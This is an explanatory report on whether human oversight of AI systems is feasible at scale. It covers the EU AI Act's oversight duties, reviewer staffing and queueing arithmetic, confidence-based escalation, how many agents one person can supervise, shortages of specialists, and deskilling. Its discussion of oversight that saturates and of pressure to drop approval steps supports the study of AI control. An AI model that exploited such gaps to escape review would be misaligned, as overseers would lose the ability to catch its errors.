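# Is effective human oversight of AI systems feasible at scale? Expertise shortages, attention limits and changing operating conditions

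## What does human oversight of an AI system involve, and when does it count as effective?

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that people deliberately monitor the system while it is in use and intervene to reduce the risk of harm. Examples include a radiologist correcting a program's reading of a brain scan, and an engineer monitoring a month of the program's results and retraining it when accuracy falls. Researchers studied the same kind of work for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production before AI spread to hiring, lending and medicine. Lawmakers have since made it a standard safeguard. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes Ben Green's review of 41 policy documents from around the world, which found calls to limit fully automated decisions and preserve human discretion. Green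 is also a leading critic of human oversight, because he found little evidence that adding a person reliably improves decisions.

In the summer of 2025, specialists in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a seminar centre in Germany, to work out what human oversight of AI should mean. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out their definition. Under this definition, oversight is a deliberately assigned role, so a user who happens to notice a mistake is not an overseer. An overseer monitors the system by comparing its behaviour with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. The overseer can intervene by correcting an output, halting a process, passing a case to someone else or redesigning the system. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

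That last clause is hard to satisfy because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the overseers. A hospital cannot satisfy it just by showing that it assigned staff to oversight or went a year without accidents, since a good program might have had the same record unsupervised. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), uses a somewhat broader test that also counts gains in fairness and decision quality, but it too looks for a tangible effect on outcomes.

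### Layers and standards

One example from Gaube and colleagues is a program that checks computed tomography (CT) scans of the head for fresh bleeding. The program highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. Radiologists or emergency doctors review the highlighted regions, interpret the images and decide on treatment. A missed bleed, a late diagnosis or a needless procedure could harm the patient.

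Oversight of this work has at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a radiologist notices that the program has misread a scan and corrects that patient's report before the error does harm. Systemic oversight covers the program's behaviour across many patients. A clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change over time in the program's inputs, behaviour or accuracy. A governance committee may then restrict the program to certain patient groups, or the clinical lead may suspend it for some conditions and report the fault to the vendor. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts, for example when a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining in response to patient reports.

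These layers depend on each other. The radiologist can fix one report but cannot retrain the program, and the safety officer who sees only aggregate figures learns of a patient's injury late. But dividing the work also creates a risk. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, writing down who did what showed that two designated overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other.

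The framework sets three standards for how much oversight has to achieve, each harder to meet than the one before. Handover requires a person to take over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If a program that reads scans crashes, for example, a radiologist who knows the state of the queue reads them unaided. Error detection is harder because the program has given an answer and the person must notice that it is wrong. Synergy, the most demanding standard, requires the overseer to step in on wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, well enough that the person and AI together do better than either would alone. A contract that promises only "human oversight" could mean any of these, and a hospital with a radiologist on call might meet the handover standard while falling far short of synergy.

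### In the loop and on the loop

Many terms for oversight describe a person's position relative to an automated "loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where a user had to prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where a person had to authorise consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's feedback helped train the model. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) instead distinguishes these terms by the person's causal role. A human in the loop works as a gate, because an action waits for their approval. A human on the loop works as a switch, because the system acts by itself while they watch and can stop it. On an influential scale of automation levels, the computer acts at level 5 if the person approves, and at level 6 unless the person vetoes in time. If the reviewer leaves the desk, the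 work halts at level 5 but all of it goes through at level 6.

Requiring a person to approve every decision sounds safer, and many organisations start there. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that human in the loop is the present default, and many expected a move to human on the loop as confidence in the systems grows. Baum and Laux, however, argue that required approval is not in itself oversight. Someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgment, completes a step in the process but checks nothing. On their account, a person acting as an overseer is always on the loop, meaning that they are prepared to monitor and able to intervene, but ordinary decisions can go through without them.

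One person can still hold both roles, like the radiologist who uses the program to reach a diagnosis and also has to catch its errors. Using the program makes the radiologist familiar with it, which helps, but may reduce the critical distance that oversight requires. Where no second person is available at the front line, Baum and Laux would add an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance layer.

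The timing of oversight matters as much as the overseer's position. A person who watches live can stop an output, but one who reads the logs every Friday can only change how the system makes later decisions, unless the organisation holds its decisions back until the review is done. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that delayed review will become more common because it allows greater scale. However, some of the harm has already happened by the time a delayed review takes place.

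The pressure to delay review is strongest with AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each agent action "impossible by construction". This overstates the limits of current products, since many agents stop to ask their users for permission. But the trend is away from approving each action, because a user who had to approve every step would gain little from delegating the task.

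### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Measuring harm shows whether oversight worked, but usually only after the fact. Whoever designs an overseer's job needs to know the requirements beforehand. Sterz and colleagues derive these requirements from the risk. A person can reliably avert a harm only if some action would avert it, they can carry out that action, they know that the harm is coming and what would help, and they want to prevent it.

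The first requirement is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Overseers lack it if the stop button is broken, or if they have a right to object but the organisation ignores their objections by default. Epistemic access means that overseers have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They need to know, though not perfectly, what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. Self-control means that overseers can decide on any course of action open to them and follow through with it. Lack of sleep can destroy self-control, and so can uneventful work. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering.

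The remaining condition is fitting intentions, which means that the overseer wants to reduce risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. A personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness may find that the two duties conflict.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. If a company names an overseer but gives them only a few seconds per case and no authority to stop the system, it has not made them responsible for the result, whatever is in the job description. Gaube and colleagues warn of the same arrangement, in which people are held responsible without the means to prevent harm and everyone else has an illusion of control.

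Sterz and colleagues derived the conditions by conceptual argument, not by testing overseers. They deliberately left the thresholds open because overseers need different powers and knowledge for a factory robot than for a university admissions tool. A checklist from the European data protection office, EDPS (2026), similarly calls for more formal and robust oversight of high-risk processing and lighter arrangements elsewhere. This flexibility is sensible, but it means the definition doesn't specify how much knowledge or power is enough.

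### What the EU AI Act asks

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine among the fields affected. The duty falls on both the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority.

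The provider's part is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of July 2026. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those that arise from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

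- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation over contrary evidence or to miss what the system did not flag;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

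An extra rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. In Baum and Laux's terms, this requirement is a gate, and it is the only one in either article that sets a minimum number of overseers.

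Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They remain free to decide how to organise their own staff.

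Sterz and colleagues compared their conditions with the text that Parliament approved in 2024. They found that it reflected causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but had little direct equivalent for fitting intentions. A more important gap for large deployments is that neither article sets a maximum number of cases per overseer, a minimum time per case or a share of errors that overseers must catch. The requirements depend on words such as "effectively" and "necessary", and it is disputed whether anyone can test compliance with them.

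These duties do not bind anyone yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. Articles 14 and 26 will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives employment, education and access to essential services as examples of the fields these systems cover. The two articles will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a private employer could keep using an older, unchanged hiring tool without having to meet these duties. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

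### Counting what a reviewer catches

The law gives no numbers, so anyone who wants to know whether a reviewer (an overseer who checks individual outputs) makes a difference has to measure it. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the reviewer's work as signal detection, which means telling a real signal from noise when the evidence is uncertain. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong.

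| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | 16 hits | 4 misses | 20 |
| Output is correct | 49 false alarms | 931 correct passes | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all cases that contain an error, is 2%. The reviewer catches 16 of the 20 errors. These are hits, and the four that get through are misses, so the hit rate is 80%. The reviewer also flags or rejects 5% of the correct outputs, and these are false alarms.

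Catching four errors in five looks respectable, but only 16 of the 65 flags, about one in four, point to a real error. If a flag merely prompts a second look, a false one only wastes time. But if the reviewer replaces every flagged output, correcting all 16 real errors and spoiling all 49 outputs that were right, the number of wrong results rises from 20 to 53. This is why the synergy standard counts the harm that interventions cause.

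A more accurate system does not remove the difficulty. If only 2 outputs in 1,000 are wrong and the reviewer performs exactly as before, the reviewer would be expected to catch 1.6 errors and raise about 50 false alarms, so roughly 3% of flags would be real errors. A hospital also cannot tell during routine work how many errors the reviewer missed. In the earlier example, it can recheck the 65 flagged scans, but the 4 missed errors are among the 935 that passed, and they stay undetected until a patient deteriorates or someone reads the scans again.

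### What "at scale" adds

Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which people sometimes caught the errors of automated systems. Wider use of these systems adds to the load on each person qualified to oversee them. The number of scans may double while the number of radiologists stays the same, which leaves less time and attention for each case. A hospital may add programs for chest X-rays and mammograms, and the same staff must learn the different ways each can fail. Or one program may run in ten hospitals with different scanners, patients and protocols, so that a reading the overseer would be right to accept in one hospital is a mistake in another. Recruitment can relieve this load only to the extent that qualified people are available.

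The feasibility question is therefore whether overseers can still make harm substantially less likely and less severe as the number of cases, systems and settings per qualified person increases. The comparison is with having no overseers, and it counts the harm caused by overseers' own mistaken interventions.

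## How many reviewers does a growing deployment need?

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to make 10,000 decisions a day on small claims, and wants a person to check each one before it takes effect. If each check takes 3 minutes, a day's decisions need 500 hours of checking. If each reviewer has 6 productive hours a day, the insurer needs 84 reviewers. The figures are invented, and this estimate is low because it leaves out holidays and assumes that reviewers never tire or perform worse under a heavy workload.

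### Why reviewers need idle time

Those 84 people can make 10,080 checks a day, which leaves almost no slack. Claims arrive in bunches, some take longer than others, and a reviewer who is idle at ten o'clock cannot save that time for the rush at eleven. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how much this matters. In its simplest model, cases arrive at random, one reviewer takes them in order, and some reviews take much longer than others.

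Let S be the average review time and W the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review. Let ρ be the reviewer's utilisation, the share of working time spent reviewing. On average, the cases already in line when a new one arrives take ρW to clear. The new case waits for them and then needs its own review, so W = S + ρW, which rearranges to:

W = S ÷ (1 − ρ)

With 3-minute reviews, a case takes on average 15 minutes, including waiting time, when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 30 minutes at 90%, an hour at 95% and five hours at 99%. A reviewer at 95% handles about a fifth more cases than at 80%, but the average case takes four times as long. To keep reviewers busy only 80% of the time, the insurer needs 105 of them instead of 84.

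The single-reviewer formula overstates waits for a large team that shares one queue. With 105 interchangeable reviewers, somebody is nearly always free, and long waits appear only when the whole team is within a percent or two of full load. But organisations can seldom pool everyone. There may be only one person on the night shift, or two who can read claims in Dutch, and the formula is a fair guide to how long their cases wait. Even a large pool needs spare capacity for busy periods. A team staffed for 80% utilisation can absorb a surge in cases of up to 25%.

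When cases arrive faster than reviewers can check them, the backlog keeps growing. If volume rises by a tenth to 11,000 decisions a day and the insurer still has 84 reviewers, 920 cases are left over each day, and the backlog reaches 18,400 after 20 working days. The insurer can hire, let customers wait or allow less time for each check. Cutting the average check from 3 minutes to 2 minutes 40 seconds lets the team keep up, but the day's figures would not show that anyone had looked less carefully. Tate and Yang describe this problem in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, drawing on an industry panel they held in New Zealand. Reviewers of AI-written reports said they sometimes had to "let it go" because they could not keep up.

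### What a 5% sample can and cannot do

The insurer could instead check a random 5% of decisions. That is 500 cases and 25 hours of work a day, which five people can manage.

If 1% of decisions are wrong, there are 100 wrong decisions a day. The sample will contain about five of them, and the other 95 or so will take effect without anyone seeing them. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate and n is the number of cases checked. With p at 0.01 and n at 500, the insurer learns that its error rate is about 1%, give or take 0.9 percentage points. This is an approximation because the sample contains so few errors, and an exact calculation gives a range of roughly 0.3% to 2.3%.

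The margin of error depends on how many cases the reviewers check and hardly at all on how many the system decides. At 100,000 decisions a day, the same five people checking 500 cases would measure the error rate just as precisely. Sampling therefore scales much better than full review, but the number of errors it misses grows with volume. At that volume, about 995 wrong decisions a day would go unseen.

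Samples also take time to reveal a change in the error rate. If the rate doubled to 2%, reviewers would expect ten errors a day instead of five, but even at the old rate, chance would produce ten or more on about one day in thirty. Over a working week they would expect 50 errors instead of 25, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Sampling works worst for errors that are rare and severe. A mistake that happens once in 10,000 decisions would appear in the sample about once every 20 days, after about 19 others had gone through unreviewed.

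The estimate also depends on the reviewers' accuracy. The reviewer in the earlier table, who catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs, would flag about 4 real errors and 25 correct decisions in a sample of 500. The insurer would then conclude that nearly 6% of its decisions were wrong. Rechecking the 29 flagged cases more slowly removes most of the distortion and takes an hour or two, so reviewers can spend much more time on each case in a small sample than in a full review.

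Checking every decision before it takes effect is real-time oversight, and it makes sense where a single error can do serious, irreversible harm. Checking a sample, which is a form of systemic oversight, lets the insurer judge whether the system meets its error threshold, whether its accuracy has drifted and whether to suspend it, but does almost nothing for the individual customer whose claim the system wrongly refused.

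### Checking the doubtful cases

An organisation can also send reviewers only the cases the AI is most likely to have got wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at the data and evaluation company Scale AI, calculated how much review this would take. They ran 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence in the answer. The researchers tested a rule that accepted every answer above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a clinician. They chose each agent's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

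The combined reliability of the agent and the clinician is c × a + (1 − c) × h, where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the clinician's success rate on the rest. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate when working alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But showing with statistical confidence that the combined reliability was at least 76% required human review of 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5. An insurer with 10,000 checks that each take three minutes to review would need 33 reviewers with GPT-5.4 and 25 with Sonnet 5.

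The two agents were wrong about equally often, but Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. A buyer who compares agents only by accuracy would miss this difference and its effect on the review load. Chatrath and colleagues set thresholds with a 5-point safety margin, so they were in effect aiming for 81%. By the formula above, an agent whose confidence carried no information would have needed still more review, covering nearly half its cases.

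These percentages depend on Chatrath and colleagues' assumption that a clinician's review would succeed nine times in ten, as no clinician actually reviewed the escalated cases. The assumption caps the reliability of the arrangement at 90%, however many cases people check. It may also be optimistic, because escalated cases are likely to be harder than average. Even 76% is a low standard for clinical work, since it allows nearly one audit in four to be wrong.

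### How many agents can one person supervise?

The insurer's reviewers handle separate decisions that take a few minutes each. Supervising an agent is different because the work goes on between checks, and a person can attend to other agents in the meantime. Robotics researchers met this problem when they asked how many robots one operator could run. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University developed a measure called fan-out for it in the early 2000s. In its common form:

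fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can safely run unattended, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to put it back on course. If a robot runs safely for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, the operator can attend to nine others while it runs. The fan-out, or the number of robots one operator can handle, is therefore 10. Driverless-vehicle companies do a similar calculation to decide how many vehicles to assign to each remote operator.

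Coding agents show how widely the answer can vary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked alone for a median of about 45 seconds at a time. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. If each intervention took 45 seconds, one person could supervise two agents that stop at the median interval. If the agents ran for 45 minutes and each intervention took 5 minutes, one person could supervise 10.

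The second figure is an upper limit. It assumes that the operator is always busy and that the agents stop one after another. Real agents stop at random, so the queueing formula applies again and some of them wait. The operator also needs time to recall what each agent was doing, which adds to interaction time. Longer runs also produce more work to check. If an agent runs ten times as long and its output takes ten times as long to review, the fan-out hardly changes.

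A more serious difficulty is that the formula depends on how long an agent can *safely* run, while usage data show only how long people left it alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the original error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error came 18% of the way through the run. In a 45-minute run, that would be after about eight minutes, with the remaining 37 minutes of work built on the mistake. In 72% of the failed runs, the record held evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A supervisor who looks only at the end of the run may therefore have to search a long record for the cause. The exact percentages are uncertain because most of the runs were short and a language model did the annotation.

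Fan-out also assumes that the machines are independent. When agents pass work to each other, one mistake can cause several to go wrong at once, using up the operator's spare capacity when it is most needed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures organisations should plan for.

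### Loads in practice

Many organisations have kept neglect time short on purpose. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) analysed survey answers about 86 systems in live or pilot use. The answers came from people who build agents and were collected between July and October 2025. Of the 60 who answered the question, 68% said their agent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. In interviews, teams said they limited autonomy to keep the agents reliable. In some cases the agent only recommended an action and an engineer carried it out. Two teams sent low-confidence answers to experts and checked a random share of the confident ones.

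Such limits keep each check small but make checks frequent. An agent that stops every ten steps needs 20 interventions to finish a 200-step task. This worked for deployments that were often small, as 43% of the surveyed systems served only hundreds of users. The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks and events, and agents have become considerably more capable since, so the survey is a better guide to cautious practice in 2025 than to the present.

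Anthropic is near the other extreme. Its study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August 2026 the agents its employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. In sessions with Claude, the company's AI model, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The share of interactive sessions devoted to "meta-work", roughly managing agents, rose from 10% to 22%.

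That rise is striking, but meta-work includes more than oversight. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean account of the study, explains that an automated classifier read 2,000 one-line chat summaries and picked out the sessions that were not direct work on a task. These sessions included reviewing other agents' work and monitoring them, but also writing reusable instructions for Claude and documenting how a team works. The 22% is also a share of sessions, so it doesn't directly measure how much of anyone's working week went to meta-work.

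The study also estimated how long employees would need just to read what their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. The results, listed in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), were 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. Reading the output of one engineer's agents would therefore take more than ten people working full time. Much of this text is intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but checking takes longer than reading, so reviewing everything the agents produce is not feasible in engineering and research.

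An agent does no harm while it waits for approval, and Hochstein notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. But a company that sees waiting agents as lost output has a reason to remove the approval steps. Employees also struggle to decide which agent to answer first. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as a child with a bleeding finger. If every request looks urgent, employees have to open each one to find out which matter, which uses up the attention that sorting was supposed to save.

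### Does volume outrun improvement?

Better systems should need less review per case, and people do seem to step in less often. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, an interactive summary of an earlier study of the company's staff, compares Claude Code sessions in February and August 2025. The average number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the number of actions the agent took in a row rose from 9.8 to 21.2. Fewer turns may mean that the agent needed less correction or that people checked less, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

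The total load is the number of cases, times the share that people review, times the minutes per review. If the number of cases grows fivefold, the average review time per case has to fall by 80% to keep the load the same. The table applies this to the insurer, assuming every reviewer works the full 6 hours.

| | Decisions a day | Share reviewed | Minutes per review | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
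| Today | 10,000 | 100% | 3 | 84 |
| Five times the volume | 50,000 | 100% | 3 | 417 |
| Only doubtful cases reviewed | 50,000 | 30% | 3 | 125 |
| Doubtful cases take twice as long | 50,000 | 30% | 6 | 250 |
| Random sample of 500 | 50,000 | 1% | 3 | 5 |

Fivefold growth is plausible. Park reports that code changes per engineer at Anthropic reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level within months. The drop in human turns was about a third over six months. The two figures come from different periods and measure different things, but if both held for the same work, total human turns would more than triple. Growth elsewhere is slower. A usage study by Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. It also found that the value of a typical Claude Code task rose by about 25% over seven months, so mistakes may be getting more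 expensive.

The time per review may not fall either, because when only doubtful cases reach a person, the easy ones no longer bring down the average. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), a talk about checking the growing volume of AI-written code, Maja Trębacz of OpenAI says she more than once dismissed an AI reviewer's comment on her own code and discovered only after an hour's work that the comment was right. Tate and Yang write that AI can similarly produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes that an expert then needs hours to correct. At that rate, one person generating reports could keep several experts busy.

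The reply is stronger when it concerns errors instead of cases. Suppose that volume grows fivefold while the error rate falls from 1% to 0.2%. The insurer still makes 100 wrong decisions a day. Reviewing every case to find them now takes 2,500 hours a day instead of 500, or 25 hours per error instead of 5, even if the reviewers miss nothing. Cutting back on review is then a reasonable response to a better system, as long as the insurer and its customers can tolerate the errors that get through.

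That defence requires quality to improve about as fast as volume grows. The Anthropic study compared code written by agents with code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase, and found no difference in how often colleagues later deleted or reversed the changes. But five times as many changes of equal quality contain about five times as many faults, and deletions and reversals reflect only the faults that somebody noticed.

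On this evidence, volume is outpacing the savings from selective review. Selective review can cut the load by more than half, as it did for both agents in the clinical audits, but growth cancels that saving once volume has roughly tripled. Any further growth requires either a better way to pick out errors or more reviewers. For the insurer in the fourth row of the table, adding reviewers means tripling its staff to 250, all of them qualified to judge the hardest claims.

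## Are there enough people with the skills to oversee AI?

An insurer can triple its reviewing staff only if enough qualified people are available. Overseers need to understand the field in which the system works, such as medicine, credit or power grids, and how the system tends to fail. They also need to know what the law requires and how easily people, including themselves, misjudge a machine's output.

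### What one safety officer has to know

The clinical safety officer responsible for the head-scan program needs all four kinds of knowledge. In the framework of Gaube and colleagues, this officer reviews patterns in the program's errors and considers how false positives and missed bleeds affect patients and hospital operations. If the program flagged 60 of 1,000 scans in February and 90 of 1,000 in March (invented figures), the officer would face the questions in the table.

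| Kind of knowledge | What the officer has to find out |
|---|---|
| Medicine | Are the extra flags real bleeds, and what happens to a patient if one is missed or wrongly treated? |
| The system | Did the vendor update the program, did a new scanner change the images, or is the rise due to chance? |
| Law | Must the hospital suspend the program, and whom must it inform? |
| Human judgment | The radiologists agreed with most of the flags. Were the flags right, or did seeing them first sway the radiologists? |

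A basic statistical test shows that chance would produce a difference this large only about once in a hundred times. The other questions are harder for one profession to answer alone. A radiologist can tell whether a bright patch is blood but may not suspect that a scanner setting has disrupted the program. A data scientist might check the scanner first but could not say whether the extra flags are harmless. Gaube and colleagues add that fixing a fault can require tracing it through data sources, suppliers and layers of the model.

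The number of qualified people falls quickly when oversight requires several skills at once. Suppose that one doctor in ten knew enough about software and statistics, that one in ten knew enough law, and that the two kinds of knowledge were unrelated. Then one doctor in a hundred would have both. A hospital with 500 doctors would have five such people, all of whom would also have patients to treat.

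### Too few specialists

A hospital may be short of radiologists, or it may have enough but none who also understand software and law. These problems have different remedies, and the shortage of radiologists is much better documented.

The UK's Royal College of Radiologists takes an annual census of radiology departments. *UK radiology workforce gap widens* reports that the 2025 census found a 32% shortfall of consultant radiologists, equal to more than 2,300 full-time doctors. These figures imply that the UK needs roughly 7,200 consultants and has about 4,900. The College expects the shortfall to reach 40% by 2030 if nothing is done, and says demand for complex imaging is growing twice as fast as the workforce.

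Cancer medicine has a similar shortage. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Oncology Census 2025* put the shortfall of consultant clinical oncologists at 17% and forecast 26% by 2030. Over the past five years, radiotherapy treatments grew by 4% a year and chemotherapy treatments by 5.2%, while the workforce grew by 3.6%. These specialties already have too few doctors for ordinary clinical work, so checking an AI system takes specialists away from patients unless the system saves at least as much time elsewhere.

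Part of the gap is a lack of funded posts. AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR releases latest data on workforce* reports that 36% of UK radiology departments had a freeze on hiring radiologists in 2025, up from 19% in 2024. The UK also has fewer radiologists than most comparable countries, with 10.3 per 100,000 people, counting trainees, against an EU average of 12.7 and 15.8 in Denmark, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows*. A shortage this severe is therefore avoidable, though closing it would take years and money.

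### Too few people with mixed skills

Estimates of how many people combine clinical, technical and legal knowledge are much less reliable than counts of radiologists, who belong to a recognised specialty. People with this combination of knowledge do not share a single profession, and different employers may call them safety officers, risk managers or AI governance leads.

Regulators need such people too, and the Digital Omnibus has increased the need. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the new duties of the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI. It alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines. It will receive reports of serious incidents from the companies it alone supervises, be responsible for checking that their systems conform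 to the Act, and carry out remote and on-site inspections. Each of these tasks requires people who can follow both a technical explanation and a legal argument.

The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* argues that the Office has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates, and that too few people can explain to elected bodies what a model does. Both claims are plausible and reflect observers' concern, but the article gives no staff numbers for either, so it doesn't show how large the gap is.

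### A weaker duty to train staff

Employers could narrow the gap by training their existing staff. The AI Act's rule on this, Article 4, concerns "AI literacy", which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

The Digital Omnibus softened the AI Act's rule on AI literacy in July 2026. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, but now they have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act states that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of national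 representatives must recommend common objectives.

In the regulation's opening recitals, the European Union justified the change by citing stakeholders' reports that a strict duty did not suit all types of providers and deployers and placed an extra burden on smaller firms in particular. The complaint is reasonable for a bakery that uses a chatbot to answer emails, but the amendment also covers hospitals that use AI to read scans.

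The practical loss may be modest, because the old text never defined a "sufficient" level. But it did let a regulator argue that a company's staff knew too little, which is now much harder. The stricter duty in Article 26 on overseers' competence will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the softer duty is the Act's main requirement for the skills of people who oversee AI at work.

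### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Training adds to the supply of overseers, but using AI may reduce it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied industrial process operators, explained how in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation".

She argues that the designers of an automated plant automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to monitor the machinery and take over when it fails. Controlling a plant by hand takes practice, but the operator gets none while the automation runs normally. The operator also has a weaker grasp of what the plant is doing at any moment, because they are watching it instead of making the decisions.

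When something unusual happens and the automation fails, the operator has to deal with a harder problem than usual, with less skill than a manual operator would have had. Better automation makes this worse because operators have fewer chances to practise when failures are rarer. Operators of a highly automated plant therefore need more training than manual operators, although the owners may have bought the automation partly so they could employ less skilled staff.

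The first people to supervise an automated process have usually done the work by hand and can draw on that experience, but their successors may never have done it.

Bainbridge explains how skill can be lost, but not how much or how fast. That depends on whether the automation replaces practice. A radiologist who reads each scan before looking at the program's answer still practises reading whole scans. Someone who looks only at the flagged regions gets less of that practice. How much the loss matters for oversight depends on whether overseers need the skill to notice errors or to take over.

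### What happened to endoscopists in Poland

The best-known test of this in medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, is a standard measure of the doctor's skill.

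In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a program in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done on days when the program was off in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the program.

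The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. This is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

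This is a substantial fall, but AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colorectal cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were tired or hurried. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits in ways that hurt their performance when the AI was off.

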